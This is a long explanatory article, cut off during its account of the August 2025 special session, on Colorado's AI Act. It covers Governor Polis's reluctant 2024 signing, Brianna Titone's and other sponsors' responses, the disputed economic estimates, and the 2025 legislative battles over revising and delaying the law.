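# Brianna Titone and Governor Polis's Reluctant Signing of the Colorado AI Act

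## What did Polis sign in May 2024, and what were his reservations?

Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, was a state law on the use of artificial intelligence in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, an apartment, a place in school or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, making Colorado the first US state with a broad law of this kind. Businesses had until 1 February 2026 to comply, but they never had to, because legislators postponed the date and Polis signed a replacement in 2026, as CBS News reported in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

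The 2024 law had three prime sponsors (the legislators who carry a bill through each chamber), all Democrats. Robert Rodriguez of Denver, the Senate majority leader, introduced it. Brianna Titone of Arvada, who represented House District 27, and Manny Rutinel of Commerce City took it through the House. Polis, also a Democrat, was an internet entrepreneur in the late 1990s before he went into politics. When he signed the bill, he sent the General Assembly (the state legislature) a letter explaining what he disliked about it. He wrote that he was signing "with reservations," and the press called the signing reluctant.

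### One rejected applicant

To see how the law works, suppose a Denver company with 200 employees advertises a job and receives 900 applications. It has bought software that scores each résumé, and its recruiters open only the top 50. A 58-year-old woman scores low, and the company rejects her.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) treats hiring as a "consequential decision," meaning one that materially affects a person's access to things like work, credit, housing, schooling or health care. An AI system is "high-risk" if it makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in one. An AI output counts as a substantial factor if it helps in making the decision and could change the result. For example, a score that determines which résumés a person opens could plainly change who is hired.

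The software company is the "developer." It must use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination." This means unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group, here older applicants, that results from using an AI system. In practice, reasonable care mostly means providing documents. The developer gives the employer a summary of the kinds of data behind the system, a description of its limits and how it was tested for discrimination, and instructions for using and monitoring it. It also posts a public statement about the high-risk systems it sells. If it learns that the product has caused discrimination, or probably has, it has 90 days to tell the state attorney general and its known customers.

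The employer, or "deployer," must use the same reasonable care. It must also have a written program for managing the risk, measured against a recognized standard such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. It must complete an impact assessment, a written review of the system's purpose, data and discrimination risks, every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. If it discovers that the software has discriminated, it too has 90 days to report. An employer with fewer than 50 staff that does not train the system on its own data is exempt from the program, the assessment and the public statement if it meets some further conditions, but it still has the duties to applicants described next.

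Before the decision, the employer must notify the applicant that an AI system will play a part in it, and include a plain-language description and a contact. After the rejection, the employer must give her the main reasons, explain how far the score contributed, and identify the type and source of the data. If the software misread her employment dates, she can correct them. She can also appeal, and a human must review the appeal if technically feasible.

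Lawyers disagreed about one further item, a notice of the right to opt out of profiling under Colorado's existing privacy act. In a client note, *Colorado Governor Signs Broad AI Bill Regulating Employment Decisions* (2024), the law firm Seyfarth extends the notice to job applicants. But the firm Robinson+Cole points out in *Colorado’s First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, published by JD Supra, that the privacy act's definition of a consumer excludes people in an employment context. On that reading, this applicant would have no right to opt out under the privacy act.

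The applicant cannot sue under the 2024 law. Only the attorney general, then Phil Weiser, can enforce it. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) lists civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. An employer that has met its listed duties is presumed to have taken reasonable care unless Weiser's office rebuts that presumption. A company that finds and fixes its own violation while following a recognized risk framework has a defense. The applicant keeps any claim she has under older discrimination law, and neither protection helps the employer against such a suit. The 2024 law mostly gives her information that a person turned down by a scoring program would otherwise have trouble getting.

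### Four weeks in the legislature

Rodriguez took much of his bill's text from a Connecticut bill. He and Connecticut state senator James Maroney had worked together on data privacy and then on AI, in a multistate group of legislators, and they hoped to give other states a common template. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reports that the Connecticut bill followed months of consultation. It passed the state Senate, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, and the bill died without a House vote one day before Colorado's final votes.

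That left Rodriguez to drop his bill or go ahead alone. According to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, the Polis administration was among those asking him to turn it into a task force. Weiser's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails. Rodriguez went ahead, telling the Senate on 3 May that "this is scary policy because we are in scary times with technology."

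The Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that the bill passed four weeks after Rodriguez introduced it on 10 April. The Senate passed it 23-11 on 3 May, which left Titone and Rutinel five days to get it through the House before the session ended. A House committee approved it 7-4 the next day, a Saturday. The full House passed it 41-22 on 8 May, the last day of the session, with about half a dozen Democrats against. Because the House had amended the text, the Senate had to vote again, and it repassed the bill 28-7 that same day. Press accounts usually give this second Senate tally, which makes support there look broader than it was on 3 May.

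So business groups had a point when they called Colorado's process rushed, though the complaint did not fit the Connecticut text on which the bill was based. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) dated its veto request 7 May, before the bill had passed. It told Polis that nobody had checked which harms existing law already covered, and that small firms would give up useful tools for fear of litigation and compliance costs. The Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group, also urged him to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

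The similarly named Colorado Technology Association, with more than 300 member companies, wrote to Polis the day before he signed. In the letter, which it shared with The Colorado Sun, the association objected that the law defined AI so broadly that it might cover all software. It also argued that because rejected people cannot tell whether an algorithm discriminated against them, they would appeal any decision they disliked. The law does allow an appeal of any adverse consequential decision that an AI system contributes to. But the difficulty of detecting discrimination is also the best argument for that right, since applicants who had to show discrimination first could almost never appeal.

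Some of the fears went further than the law's wording. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver startup Thumper.ai, worried about liability if a bank or an employer misused a general-purpose tool his company had sold. The developer's duty of care covers risks from a high-risk system's "intended and contracted uses," which would have given him a reasonable defense. Still, a small company would want to pay a lawyer before relying on that phrase, and that expense was part of the industry's complaint.

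### The signing letter

Polis's deepest objection was to liability without intent. In a passage quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, he wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this bill regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent." He asked legislators to "reexamine this concept." Requiring intent could have left the law with little effect, because a scoring tool has no intentions and an employer that buys one rarely means to screen out older people.

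His claim is about half right as an account of American law. The Harvard Law Review's survey *Discrimination* explains that the Supreme Court has read the Constitution's equal protection clause as barring, in effect, only intentional discrimination. But since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, the court has read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act as also forbidding neutral-looking hiring practices that disproportionately shut out a protected group, unless the employer can justify them. Federal housing law has a similar rule. Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* makes the narrower and more defensible claim that the plaintiff has to prove intent in most Colorado discrimination cases.

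The bill was also milder than "regardless of intent" suggests. It required companies to use reasonable care, so a discriminatory result alone did not put them in breach. Its definition of discrimination covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. A court could have read that word to include the existing legal tests, including the employer's chance to justify a practice, but the drafters did not say so explicitly.

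Polis also objected to what he called a "complex compliance regime," with only narrow exceptions for small deployers. The example of the rejected applicant supports that description. The best evidence that the law's reach was unclear comes from the state government itself. Colorado's Judicial Department read the law as covering any work that an electronic system completes without a human, and estimated that it would need $673,957 and 7.6 full-time positions in the first year. The legislature's nonpartisan fiscal staff thought the definition was narrower and included no extra appropriation in the fiscal note. The courts had a financial interest in their reading. Still, a ten-person company had reason to be nervous when two parts of the state government disagreed this much about what counted as an AI system.

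Polis also worried that a patchwork of state rules could "tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market." (The Colorado Sun has "defer"; the other outlets that quoted the line have "deter.") Fortune (2024) counted six similar bills in other states that year. But Connecticut's bill had failed, and the more immediate prospect was that Colorado would be the only state with such a law, as Ruthie Barko of the industry group TechNet feared.

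Polis wanted Congress to override the statute he was signing. In a passage quoted in Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*, he wrote that protecting consumers from AI discrimination was better done by a federal law that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens." Seyfarth's lawyers thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon, since the 31-page AI roadmap that a bipartisan Senate group published two days before the signing had no specific legislative proposals on employment. Polis later supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, as Reason Foundation noted.

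If Congress did nothing, he wanted the legislature to send him a bill amending the law in line with "evidence based findings." He urged the sponsors to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, and told stakeholders, including industry leaders, to use the "intervening two years" to fine-tune it. The law was actually due to take effect on 1 February 2026, about twenty and a half months after he signed it. Because Colorado's legislature meets in regular session only from January to May, that left the 2025 session and the first weeks of the 2026 session for changes. Trade groups took his request as a commitment. In a joint letter in May 2024, the American Financial Services Association and its allies reminded Polis of the partnership with legislators outlined in his signing statement (AFSA, 2024). In June he joined Weiser and Rodriguez in publicly promising to revise the law.

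### Why he signed anyway

Polis gave his main reason for signing before the bill reached his desk, telling reporters in early May that the distant start date would "leave ample time for any improvements." In the letter, he added that the guardrails, the long timeline and the limits in the final version were "adequate for me to sign this legislation today."

Polis could have vetoed SB24-205. His office's news release, which InsuranceNewsNet reprinted as *Colo. Gov. Polis Takes Action on Bills* (2024), lists six other bills that he vetoed the same day and puts SB24-205 among those he signed "administratively," without a ceremony. A veto would almost certainly have held, because the session was over and the bill's 41 House votes were short of the two-thirds needed for an override. Polis evidently preferred a flawed law with a distant deadline to starting again. The deadline was therefore the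 most important term of the bargain, since businesses would have to comply with the version he had criticized if the legislature failed to agree on changes by then.

Polis worried about what regulation might do to an industry, while consumer advocates objected mostly that this version of the bill was too weak. The advocates told The Colorado Sun that AI discrimination was already happening in background checks, résumé screening and car insurance premiums. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, disliked the enforcement provisions, the small-business exemption and the room that the trade secret exemption left for "mischief." He still thought the bill was about as good as he could hope for because, by his account, it derived from model legislation by an HR technology company. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports called it a step in the right direction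 that would need aggressive enforcement.

Workday, the HR company, said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. It congratulated Polis on the law, so the industry was also divided. In these exchanges, neither side quantified the harm it warned of in Colorado. The advocates at least named practices already in use, while the damage to innovation was still only predicted.

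### The 5.5 billion dollar estimate

In August 2025, more than a year after Polis signed the law, the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise think tank, estimated that it put $5.5 billion of state GDP and 30,000 jobs at risk by 2030. By 2026 these figures came up regularly in the debate. Kyle Shannon, a Denver tech founder who had testified against the bill, wrote in an opinion piece for The Colorado Sun that one estimate gave the same figures.

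The law was not in force, so the institute had no data on its effects and used European findings instead. In a 2018 paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman had measured venture capital investment after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and found at least 17% fewer weekly deals and 39.6% less money in the average deal. The institute assumed that Colorado would suffer similar drops and ran three versions of the analysis using a commercial model of the state economy. For 2026, for example, it projected $292 million of growth in venture investment and subtracted 17%, about $50 million.

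| Version | Assumption | Jobs forgone, 2030 | GDP forgone, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Venture capital growth falls 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| "More likely" | Venture capital growth falls 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| Headline | The whole tech sector's contribution to growth falls 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |

The famous figure is in the last row, and it is nearly forty times the one the institute called more likely. The difference comes from a single step, in which the institute treated a 40% fall in the money raised per deal as a 40% cut in the growth contribution of a sector that produces a fifth of Colorado's GDP. It gave no evidence for that step, and most of the sector has nothing to do with scoring job applicants or borrowers. The institute's summary of the results also mislabels $8.9 billion of lost business sales as lost personal income.

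In a separate calculation for businesses that use AI, the institute estimated roughly 40,000 lost jobs, but it based this figure on an assumed 1% rise in production costs across six industries. It acknowledged leaving out most effects on consumers, so none of these totals include the benefits of fairer hiring decisions.

The law could still have been expensive. The GDPR comparison is a reasonable place to start, and the venture capital versions are modest enough to be plausible, though the GDPR governs nearly all handling of personal data and the 2024 law covered a much smaller set of systems. But the estimate does not measure a cost that Colorado actually bore. A law can drive investment away before it takes effect, and Shannon cites a 2026 Colorado Chamber Foundation report that companies rethought their plans after Colorado's law passed. Testing for that effect would require comparing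 investment in Colorado and in similar states after May 2024, which the institute's model did not do.

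## How did Titone and the other sponsors respond, and what was promised?

The three sponsors presented the signing as a plain victory. On 4 June 2024 they issued a joint press release with Weiser, which appears on Rutinel's campaign site as *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (Manny for Colorado, 2024). Nobody in it mentioned that Polis had signed "with reservations." The sponsors cited his signature as evidence of Colorado's commitment to ethical technology.

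### What the sponsors told the public

In her statement, Titone answered the main charge against the law, that it would hold back Colorado's technology companies. She argued that high standards would create trust, and that AI would grow more sustainably if the law reduced "the negative industry-wide effects of poor development." She seems to have meant that careless developers make it harder for careful ones to sell their products. An employer can't easily check a résumé scorer for bias before buying it, so one bad purchase may lead the employer to avoid all such products. This is a familiar argument for product standards, but Titone gave no evidence that distrust was holding back AI sales in Colorado. Workday, which had welcomed the law, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that it hoped other states would align with it. But Workday can spread the cost of compliance over many customers, so its approval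 is weak evidence of how the law would affect startups.

In the release, Weiser credited the law with setting "a new standard for AI governance" and fostering trust. But in August 2025 he called it "really problematic" and complained that nobody had engaged him on the bill before it passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025). His office had testified on the bill, so the complaint can be true only of Weiser personally.

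There is no known comment by Titone on the signing letter itself. The closest is a 2025 remark in Denver7's *Colorado's artificial intelligence law faces uncertain future*, where she acknowledged that the sponsors "knew that there was some dissatisfaction in the law."

Rodriguez responded to Polis at an online event six days after the signing, according to Pluribus News' *Colorado senator defends landmark AI law, open to refinements before 2026*. He acknowledged the governor's call to "significantly improve" the law, said he was open to "tweaking" it, and told the audience, "I commit to get this right." He expected a legislative task force and the attorney general's rules to make the law more workable. He called it a "floor or a chassis" for others to build on, and took complaints from both business and consumer groups as a sign of balance.

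That was optimistic, because the two sides wanted opposite revisions. Consumer Reports applauded the signing and asked the legislature to strengthen the law before it took effect. In AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), 16 organizations, most of them trade groups, told Polis that the law was not ready. They also said Weiser's broad power to write rules added to the uncertainty, so their complaint included the rulemaking that Rodriguez offered as a remedy.

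### The executives' letter

In early June about 200 technology executives and investors wrote to Polis. Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* quotes their "collective concern" about the law. The Colorado Sun (2024) named some of the signers, including Bryan Leach, who ran the consumer app company Ibotta, and Kent Thiry, former head of the dialysis company DaVita. Two others, Brad Feld and David Cohen, had founded the startup program Techstars with Polis.

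Dan Caruso, another signer and the founder of the telecom company Zayo, said he learned of the bill only after it had become law, when confused investors and companies contacted him. He feared that a grocery store using AI to scan and add up purchases might have new reporting duties. This was probably a misreading, since adding up groceries does not decide whether anyone gets a job, a loan or medical care, and so would not make the checkout a high-risk system.

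Misreadings like this were common, and they cost money. In Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), a law firm's podcast, Rodriguez recalled a man who put photographs of medical equipment on his website. The man's lawyer had told him the law covered him because it mentioned health care. Rodriguez thought this absurd, but concluded that the legislature needed to specify what the law applied to.

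Caruso's larger worry was that startups would associate Colorado with extra paperwork and that investors would go elsewhere. Rodriguez had told a legislative hearing that companies only had to notify consumers, assess their tools for risk and report when something went wrong. On the podcast he said more simply that "it's really asking them to try." He conceded that he had consulted the technology industry at length but had not done enough work with small startups, and he called the venture capitalists a newer group in the fight. Polis's signature had surprised him, and by then he was unsure whether it was "a gift or a curse."

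### The five promises

Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez answered the executives on 13 June 2024, less than four weeks after the signing. In an open letter to "innovators, consumers, and all those interested in the AI space," they announced that a process to revise the law would begin that day and listed five areas for change.

| Subject | The 2024 law | The June 2024 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Broad enough that business groups feared it covered all software | Narrow it to the most high-risk systems, in line with federal measures and other technology-heavy states |
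| Who carries the duties | Developers and deployers | Focus on developers, and spare smaller companies that use AI inside software they buy |
| Enforcement | Notices, assessments and public statements, with the attorney general enforcing them | Replace "proactive disclosure" with investigations after the fact |
| Appeals | To the deployer, with human review where feasible | To the attorney general, with discrimination complaints also open to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission |
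| Young companies | Some relief for deployers with fewer than 50 staff | Consider other measures to welcome innovation, especially for early-stage companies |

The three officials also wrote that they were open to delaying the law so that Colorado could align its rules with those of other states. The trade groups had told Polis in May that a later start date would not reduce the risks to business, and delay became one of the industry's main demands only afterwards.

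Titone and Rutinel did not sign the letter, and neither the Colorado Sun nor Colorado Politics gave a reason in its coverage. Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, added his name after the Sun published its story. The letter's promises had no legal force, and the legislature's next regular session would not begin until January 2025. Polis could sign or veto a bill and Weiser could write rules, but Rodriguez was the only signer with a vote in the legislature.

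Moving duties from deployers to developers would have helped companies that only buy software. Under the 2024 law, a local business using ChatGPT could not be sure whether it had to reassess its compliance each time OpenAI changed the product. The shift would have helped Eli Wood less, because his software company, Black Flag Design, builds on open-source AI. Wood had argued that the state might penalize him for bias that came from someone else's model. A firm that adapts a model and sells the result could count as a developer, so a law focused on developers might have left him worse off.

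Titone later took a position close to the letter's on this point. In December 2025 she told Denver7 that a deployer who had used a product exactly as instructed should be able to put the blame on the developer. "That's the fair thing to do, but nobody wants to be blamed," she added.

### Would the changes have gutted the law?

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had given the law qualified support in May, told The Colorado Sun that the changes "would completely neuter the law." He warned that labor and consumer groups would strongly oppose them. He also objected that the officials had announced their plans before the task force, which included those groups, had met.

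Whether he was right depends mostly on what the officials meant by "proactive disclosure," which they did not define. If the phrase covered only companies' public statements and reports to the state, the 58-year-old applicant rejected by a résumé scorer would still learn that software had scored her and why she was rejected. If it also covered the notices to applicants, she might never find out and would have no reason to complain. The fourth promise makes Scherer's reading more plausible, because it would have replaced the applicant's appeal to the employer with a request for the attorney general to investigate.

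Weiser made the case for the change in a speech that September, *Developing a True North for Regulating AI* (Weiser, 2024). He observed that American law usually deals with discrimination after the fact, and argued that the state should not impose disclosure duties if their costs to consumers outweighed their benefits. He did not say whether they would, and he estimated neither the costs nor the benefits. A year before the 2024 law passed, he had led 23 states in recommending transparency and testing requirements together with after-the-fact enforcement, so he had not always treated them as alternatives.

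Weiser argued for safeguards when governments use AI, citing a case from the Netherlands. Dutch tax authorities used a flawed algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, with no human oversight or risk assessment. They wrongly accused as many as 26,000 parents, and the state took more than a thousand children into foster care. The case is also a good reason to require some checks in advance, because no later investigation could have fully repaired that harm.

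Titone's own comments that month do not make clear where she stood on the promises. In a public radio interview carried by Connecticut Public (2024) on 22 June, she said that someone fired by an AI process could go to the attorney general's office and have it "double check" for bias. That is closer to the appeal the three officials had just promised than to the one in the 2024 law, which went to the employer first. In his speech, Weiser also quoted her as wanting all stakeholders to understand "what these issues are and how they can be abused and misused." He presented this as support for the revision process, but she could equally have meant AI systems, which are easier to misuse than a disclosure rule.

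Caruso called the letter "the first step of the process" and said the next was to reassure investors that Colorado was still a good place to invest. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez also addressed investors at the end of the letter, declaring Colorado "open for business." But Doug Johnson of the Consumer Technology Association told Colorado Politics that his group looked forward to working with policymakers to repeal the law.

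Rodriguez kept defending the act. At a national conference of state legislators in August, he agreed to explore changes but told Axios that "the first one through the glass ceiling is the hardest" (*Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight*, 2024).

### The split over a national rule

In the June 2024 letter, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez agreed that a patchwork of state laws would burden technology companies. They hoped Colorado's law would encourage the federal government to create a national framework. Less than a year later, they disagreed about what to do while no such framework existed.

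On 14 May 2025 a House committee advanced a budget provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI and automated decisions for ten years. It would have made Colorado's law unenforceable before it took effect. In *U.S. House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years*, Gross quotes Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who pointed out that Congress was offering no rules of its own in exchange.

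Polis backed the moratorium, although his office told KUNC that he would have preferred a shorter one (*As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions*). His office argued in a statement to the Reason Foundation that a patchwork of state laws would leave consumers worse off overall, and that overriding those laws "for several years" would give Congress time to write a national policy (*Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law*). The Colorado Technology Association supported the full ten years.

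Weiser, by contrast, joined his counterparts from Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont in leading a group of 40 attorneys general who urged Congress to reject the provision (Colorado Attorney General, *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs*, 2025). In a separate letter to congressional leaders in late 2025, he wrote that Congress could properly override state rules if it put strong protections in their place and let state attorneys general enforce them (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment*). He cited the costs that Colorado's law imposed on employers as an example of the problem with a patchwork of state laws. But he opposed removing state law first and hoping for a federal law later.

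On the podcast that aired in January 2026, Rodriguez argued that a moratorium would make a federal law less likely, because Congress would have no incentive to act unless some major harm occurred. This contradicts Polis's claim that a pause would help Congress. The history of data privacy casts some doubt on both views. Colorado passed a privacy law in 2021 and many states followed, but Congress still had not passed a comprehensive one when Rodriguez spoke. Pressure from the states had not produced a federal law, and Congress had already had years to write one, so there was little reason to think that more time would be enough.

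Titone called the ten-year proposal "crazy" and told Gross it would mean a "complete free-for-all on AI with no safeguards." She argued that states often create the models that other states and the federal government later adopt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision on 1 July 2025. By then its supporters had cut the ban to five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

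President Donald Trump revived the idea in December with an executive order that singled out Colorado's law. Polis still wanted a national framework, but he told Axios (*Colorado bucks Trump's AI order*) that he was encouraged about the chances of a new state bill in 2026. Weiser threatened to sue the administration.

Titone had spoken to Denver7 for *Colorado's AI law could face changes* shortly before Trump issued the order. She called a single national rule "a great idea, if they can actually do it," but did not believe Washington would do it in a way that protected people. She said Colorado could wait a very long time for a federal law, and that the result would be "influenced by all the money that goes into AI."

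## Why did Titone oppose the delays of 2025?

Titone did not object to every delay. Twice in 2025 she proposed pushing back the 2024 law herself, by two or three months, and she sponsored two bills that would have rewritten it. She fought long delays, and delays that came without a revised law, because she expected the technology industry to stop bargaining once the deadline was far away. The law was due to start on 1 February 2026, and legislators proposed these other dates:

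| Date in 2025 | Proposed by | New start date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Rodriguez | 14 April 2026 | He had his own bill killed |
| 6 May | Rep. William Lindstedt | 1 January 2027 | Titone ran out the clock |
| 6 May | Titone | 14 April 2026 | Failed |
| 22 August | Lindstedt and Rep. Michael Carter | October 2026 | Passed a committee, never became law |
| 22 August | Titone | May 2026 | Failed |
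| 25 August | Rodriguez | 30 June 2026 | Became law |

### The task force and its bill

The sponsors had planned to revise the law through a task force, created by the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024). Titone was the bill's first-named House sponsor. Rodriguez chaired the task force, and Titone was vice chair. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists as members many of the people already arguing about the law in public, including Ruthie Barko of TechNet, Matt Scherer, Grace Gedye and Brittany Morris Saunders, who ran the Colorado Technology Association.

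The Colorado AI Impact Task Force did not settle much. Its *Final Recommendations* (2025), in a draft dated 30 January 2025, described compromise as achievable on many issues but noted "distinct differences" between industry and public interest groups on others. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado’s AI Task Force Proposes Updates to State’s AI Law* (2025), the terms that needed revising included "consequential decision," "algorithmic discrimination" and "substantial factor," which together determine what the law covers. Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025) noted that the task force's main recommendation was more meetings.

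One of the sharper arguments at the final hearing was over whether to extend the small-business exemption to developers, as some members wanted. Titone thought a company's size mattered less than its impact, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*. On that view, a ten-person startup that sold a résumé scorer to 500 employers would have a weak claim to an exemption.

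Rodriguez and Titone introduced their revision, SB25-318, on 28 April, twelve weeks after the report came out and nine days before the session ended. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the bill would have delayed the law's most expensive duties until 2027, and longer for some companies depending on their size. It also raised the threshold for the small-business exemption from 50 workers to 100, a real concession given what Titone had said about size. According to a machine-written summary on Colorado Capitol Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), the bill also redefined algorithmic discrimination to mean only violations of existing anti-discrimination law. If that is accurate, the bill would have partly addressed Polis's complaint about liability "regardless of intent."

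Business groups still objected to the bill. Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association pointed out that its exemption for anti-fraud software did not apply to consequential decisions, which now included denying someone a good or service. She read this to mean that a bank would have to notify a customer each time it blocked a suspicious card payment. Seth Sternberg, a technology executive who had served on the task force, called the bill "a last minute, poorly executed patch." He had a point about the timing, and the sponsors were at least partly responsible.

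The committee hearing on 5 May lasted under an hour. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists nine witnesses, none of whom supported the bill. Five opposed it, four of them on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association, and three wanted amendments. The ninth, Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, was neutral, and complained that industry had received "90% of what they wanted" and still refused it.

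Rodriguez had brought an amendment that would start the 2024 law on 14 April 2026. He asked Morris Saunders whether the bill was at least an improvement. She replied that if her board had thought so, it would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill. He then moved to kill the bill, and the committee agreed 5-2. "Both sides were not happy with the bill," he said afterwards. The 2024 law was now due to take effect 18 days into the next session.

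### Weiser and Polis ask for more time

In written testimony for the same hearing, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called the bill "inadequate" and recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix its problems before the session ended. His main objection was that the law would place duties on deployers unprepared for them, because so much ordinary software now contains AI. He suggested that deployers might only have to disclose that they use AI in consequential decisions, while developers would carry out the impact assessments. He would have exempted young companies that had raised no more than $10 million and earned no more than $5 million.

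He also warned that the deployers' duties would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. Nobody else could enforce the law, so if his staff could not check on all the employers, landlords and schools it covered, many of the assessments would go unread. But a developer's assessment would miss some of what matters. The company in the earlier example opened only the 50 highest-scoring résumés, and the software's maker might not know about that cutoff.

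Later that day Polis and Weiser asked legislators in a letter to "take action now" and delay the law until January 2027. Senator Michael Bennet, Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen and Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, also signed. They wanted time for consumer advocates, businesses and other states to work out a "balanced, future-ready framework." Bennet and Weiser were then rivals for the Democratic nomination for governor, so the next governor might well favor the delay too.

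### The night of 6 May

It was too late to pass a new bill, so supporters of the delay looked for one already before the legislature. They found SB25-322, a minor measure on how the attorney general handles discovery requests (demands for evidence) in consumer protection lawsuits. The Senate had passed it 35-0 that day. The 2024 law was also a consumer protection law that the attorney general enforced, so with a small change of title, they could add the delay to the bill. But the House had to give it preliminary approval by midnight, because the final vote had to wait until the next day, the last of the session.

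At about 10:20 p.m. Monica Duran, the House majority leader, got permission to limit debate to one hour. *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025), a Denver Post story reprinted by Government Technology, calls this an unusual step that leaders typically take against Republican filibusters. Lindstedt, a Democrat from Broomfield, then proposed the delay, and Shannon Bird, the bill's House sponsor, spoke in favor of it. Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) credits the motion to Bird, but the official text, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2025), has Lindstedt's name on it.

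The amendment changed 1 February 2026 to 1 January 2027 everywhere in the law except in the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system.

Lindstedt told the House that "cooler heads must prevail." He said school districts, universities, businesses and members of Congress had all asked legislators to get the rules right, and that legislators had failed to do so that year. He thought that without a delay, people could lose their jobs and legislators could be back at the Capitol before the end of the year, as they later were.

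Titone instead proposed 14 April 2026, the date Rodriguez had planned to propose the day before, but the House rejected it. Her ally Yara Zokaie, a Democrat from Fort Collins, won an amendment adding a petition clause, which would let voters challenge the act in a referendum. The House approved the amended bill on a voice vote some time after 11:30.

The House had been debating as a "committee of the whole" and still had to adopt that committee's report before midnight. Duran moved to block amendments to the report, but the motion failed 30-34, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025), so Titone and Zokaie could still offer them. Zokaie moved to record the bill as lost, and the House refused, 18-46. A second amendment failed 12-52. Titone was speaking slowly about a third when Duran interrupted her at 11:59 and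 had the remaining business carried over to Wednesday, which killed both the delay and SB25-322.

Speaker Julie McCluskie explained the next day that adjourning after midnight would have ended the House's session with more than a dozen bills still waiting. House Republicans nevertheless protested how the leadership had cut Titone off, calling it "a hostile eviction."

The 18-46 vote suggests that most of the House wanted the delay, or at least would not undo it. Titone overcame that majority by using the limited time left in the session. But her opponents had attached a major policy change to an unrelated bill with about 25 hours left, so neither side had much basis for criticizing the other's tactics.

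Titone told The Sum & Substance that companies "have had a lot of time already" to work out how to comply (*Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations*, 2025). If the state kept extending the deadline, she expected them to seek repeal, because they stood to make a lot of money without the law. She thought the February date would make everyone work harder over the summer and fall. She suggested reconvening the task force and expected to have a revised bill ready by January. She was also annoyed that AI companies had started calling legislators in alarm only after Rodriguez killed his bill.

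That complaint is decent evidence for her view. The Colorado Technology Association opposed a softer bill when one was available, and the alarm came after the original law was the only option left. She later told Denver7 that companies were "more interested in trying to get the law to go away altogether." The association said it wanted a start date of "at least 2027" to resolve serious concerns, though it also backed the ten-year federal moratorium.

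### The August special session

Polis called legislators back for 21 August, mainly to close a $783 million budget gap. In his order, printed in the Colorado House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025), he put the cost of the 2024 law to state agencies at nearly $5 million a year. He asked legislators to make the law simpler and cheaper, and to consider giving people more time to comply. Rodriguez had not wanted AI on the agenda, and said he had been prepared to work on it all summer for the regular session.

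They had four proposals to consider, according to Privacy Daily's *Colorado Legislature Motivated to Revise AI Act, Says Gov. Polis*. Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican who had sat on the task force, wanted to repeal the 2024 law. Representative Ron Weinberg, another Republican member, wanted to delay and narrow it. Lindstedt and Carter, with Senate sponsors, proposed a short bill, HB25B-1008, that required disclosure of chatbots and applied existing discrimination law to AI. Nina DiSalvo of Towards Justice, a Denver nonprofit, thought the bill's disclosure rule covered so few situations that it was nearly meaningless.

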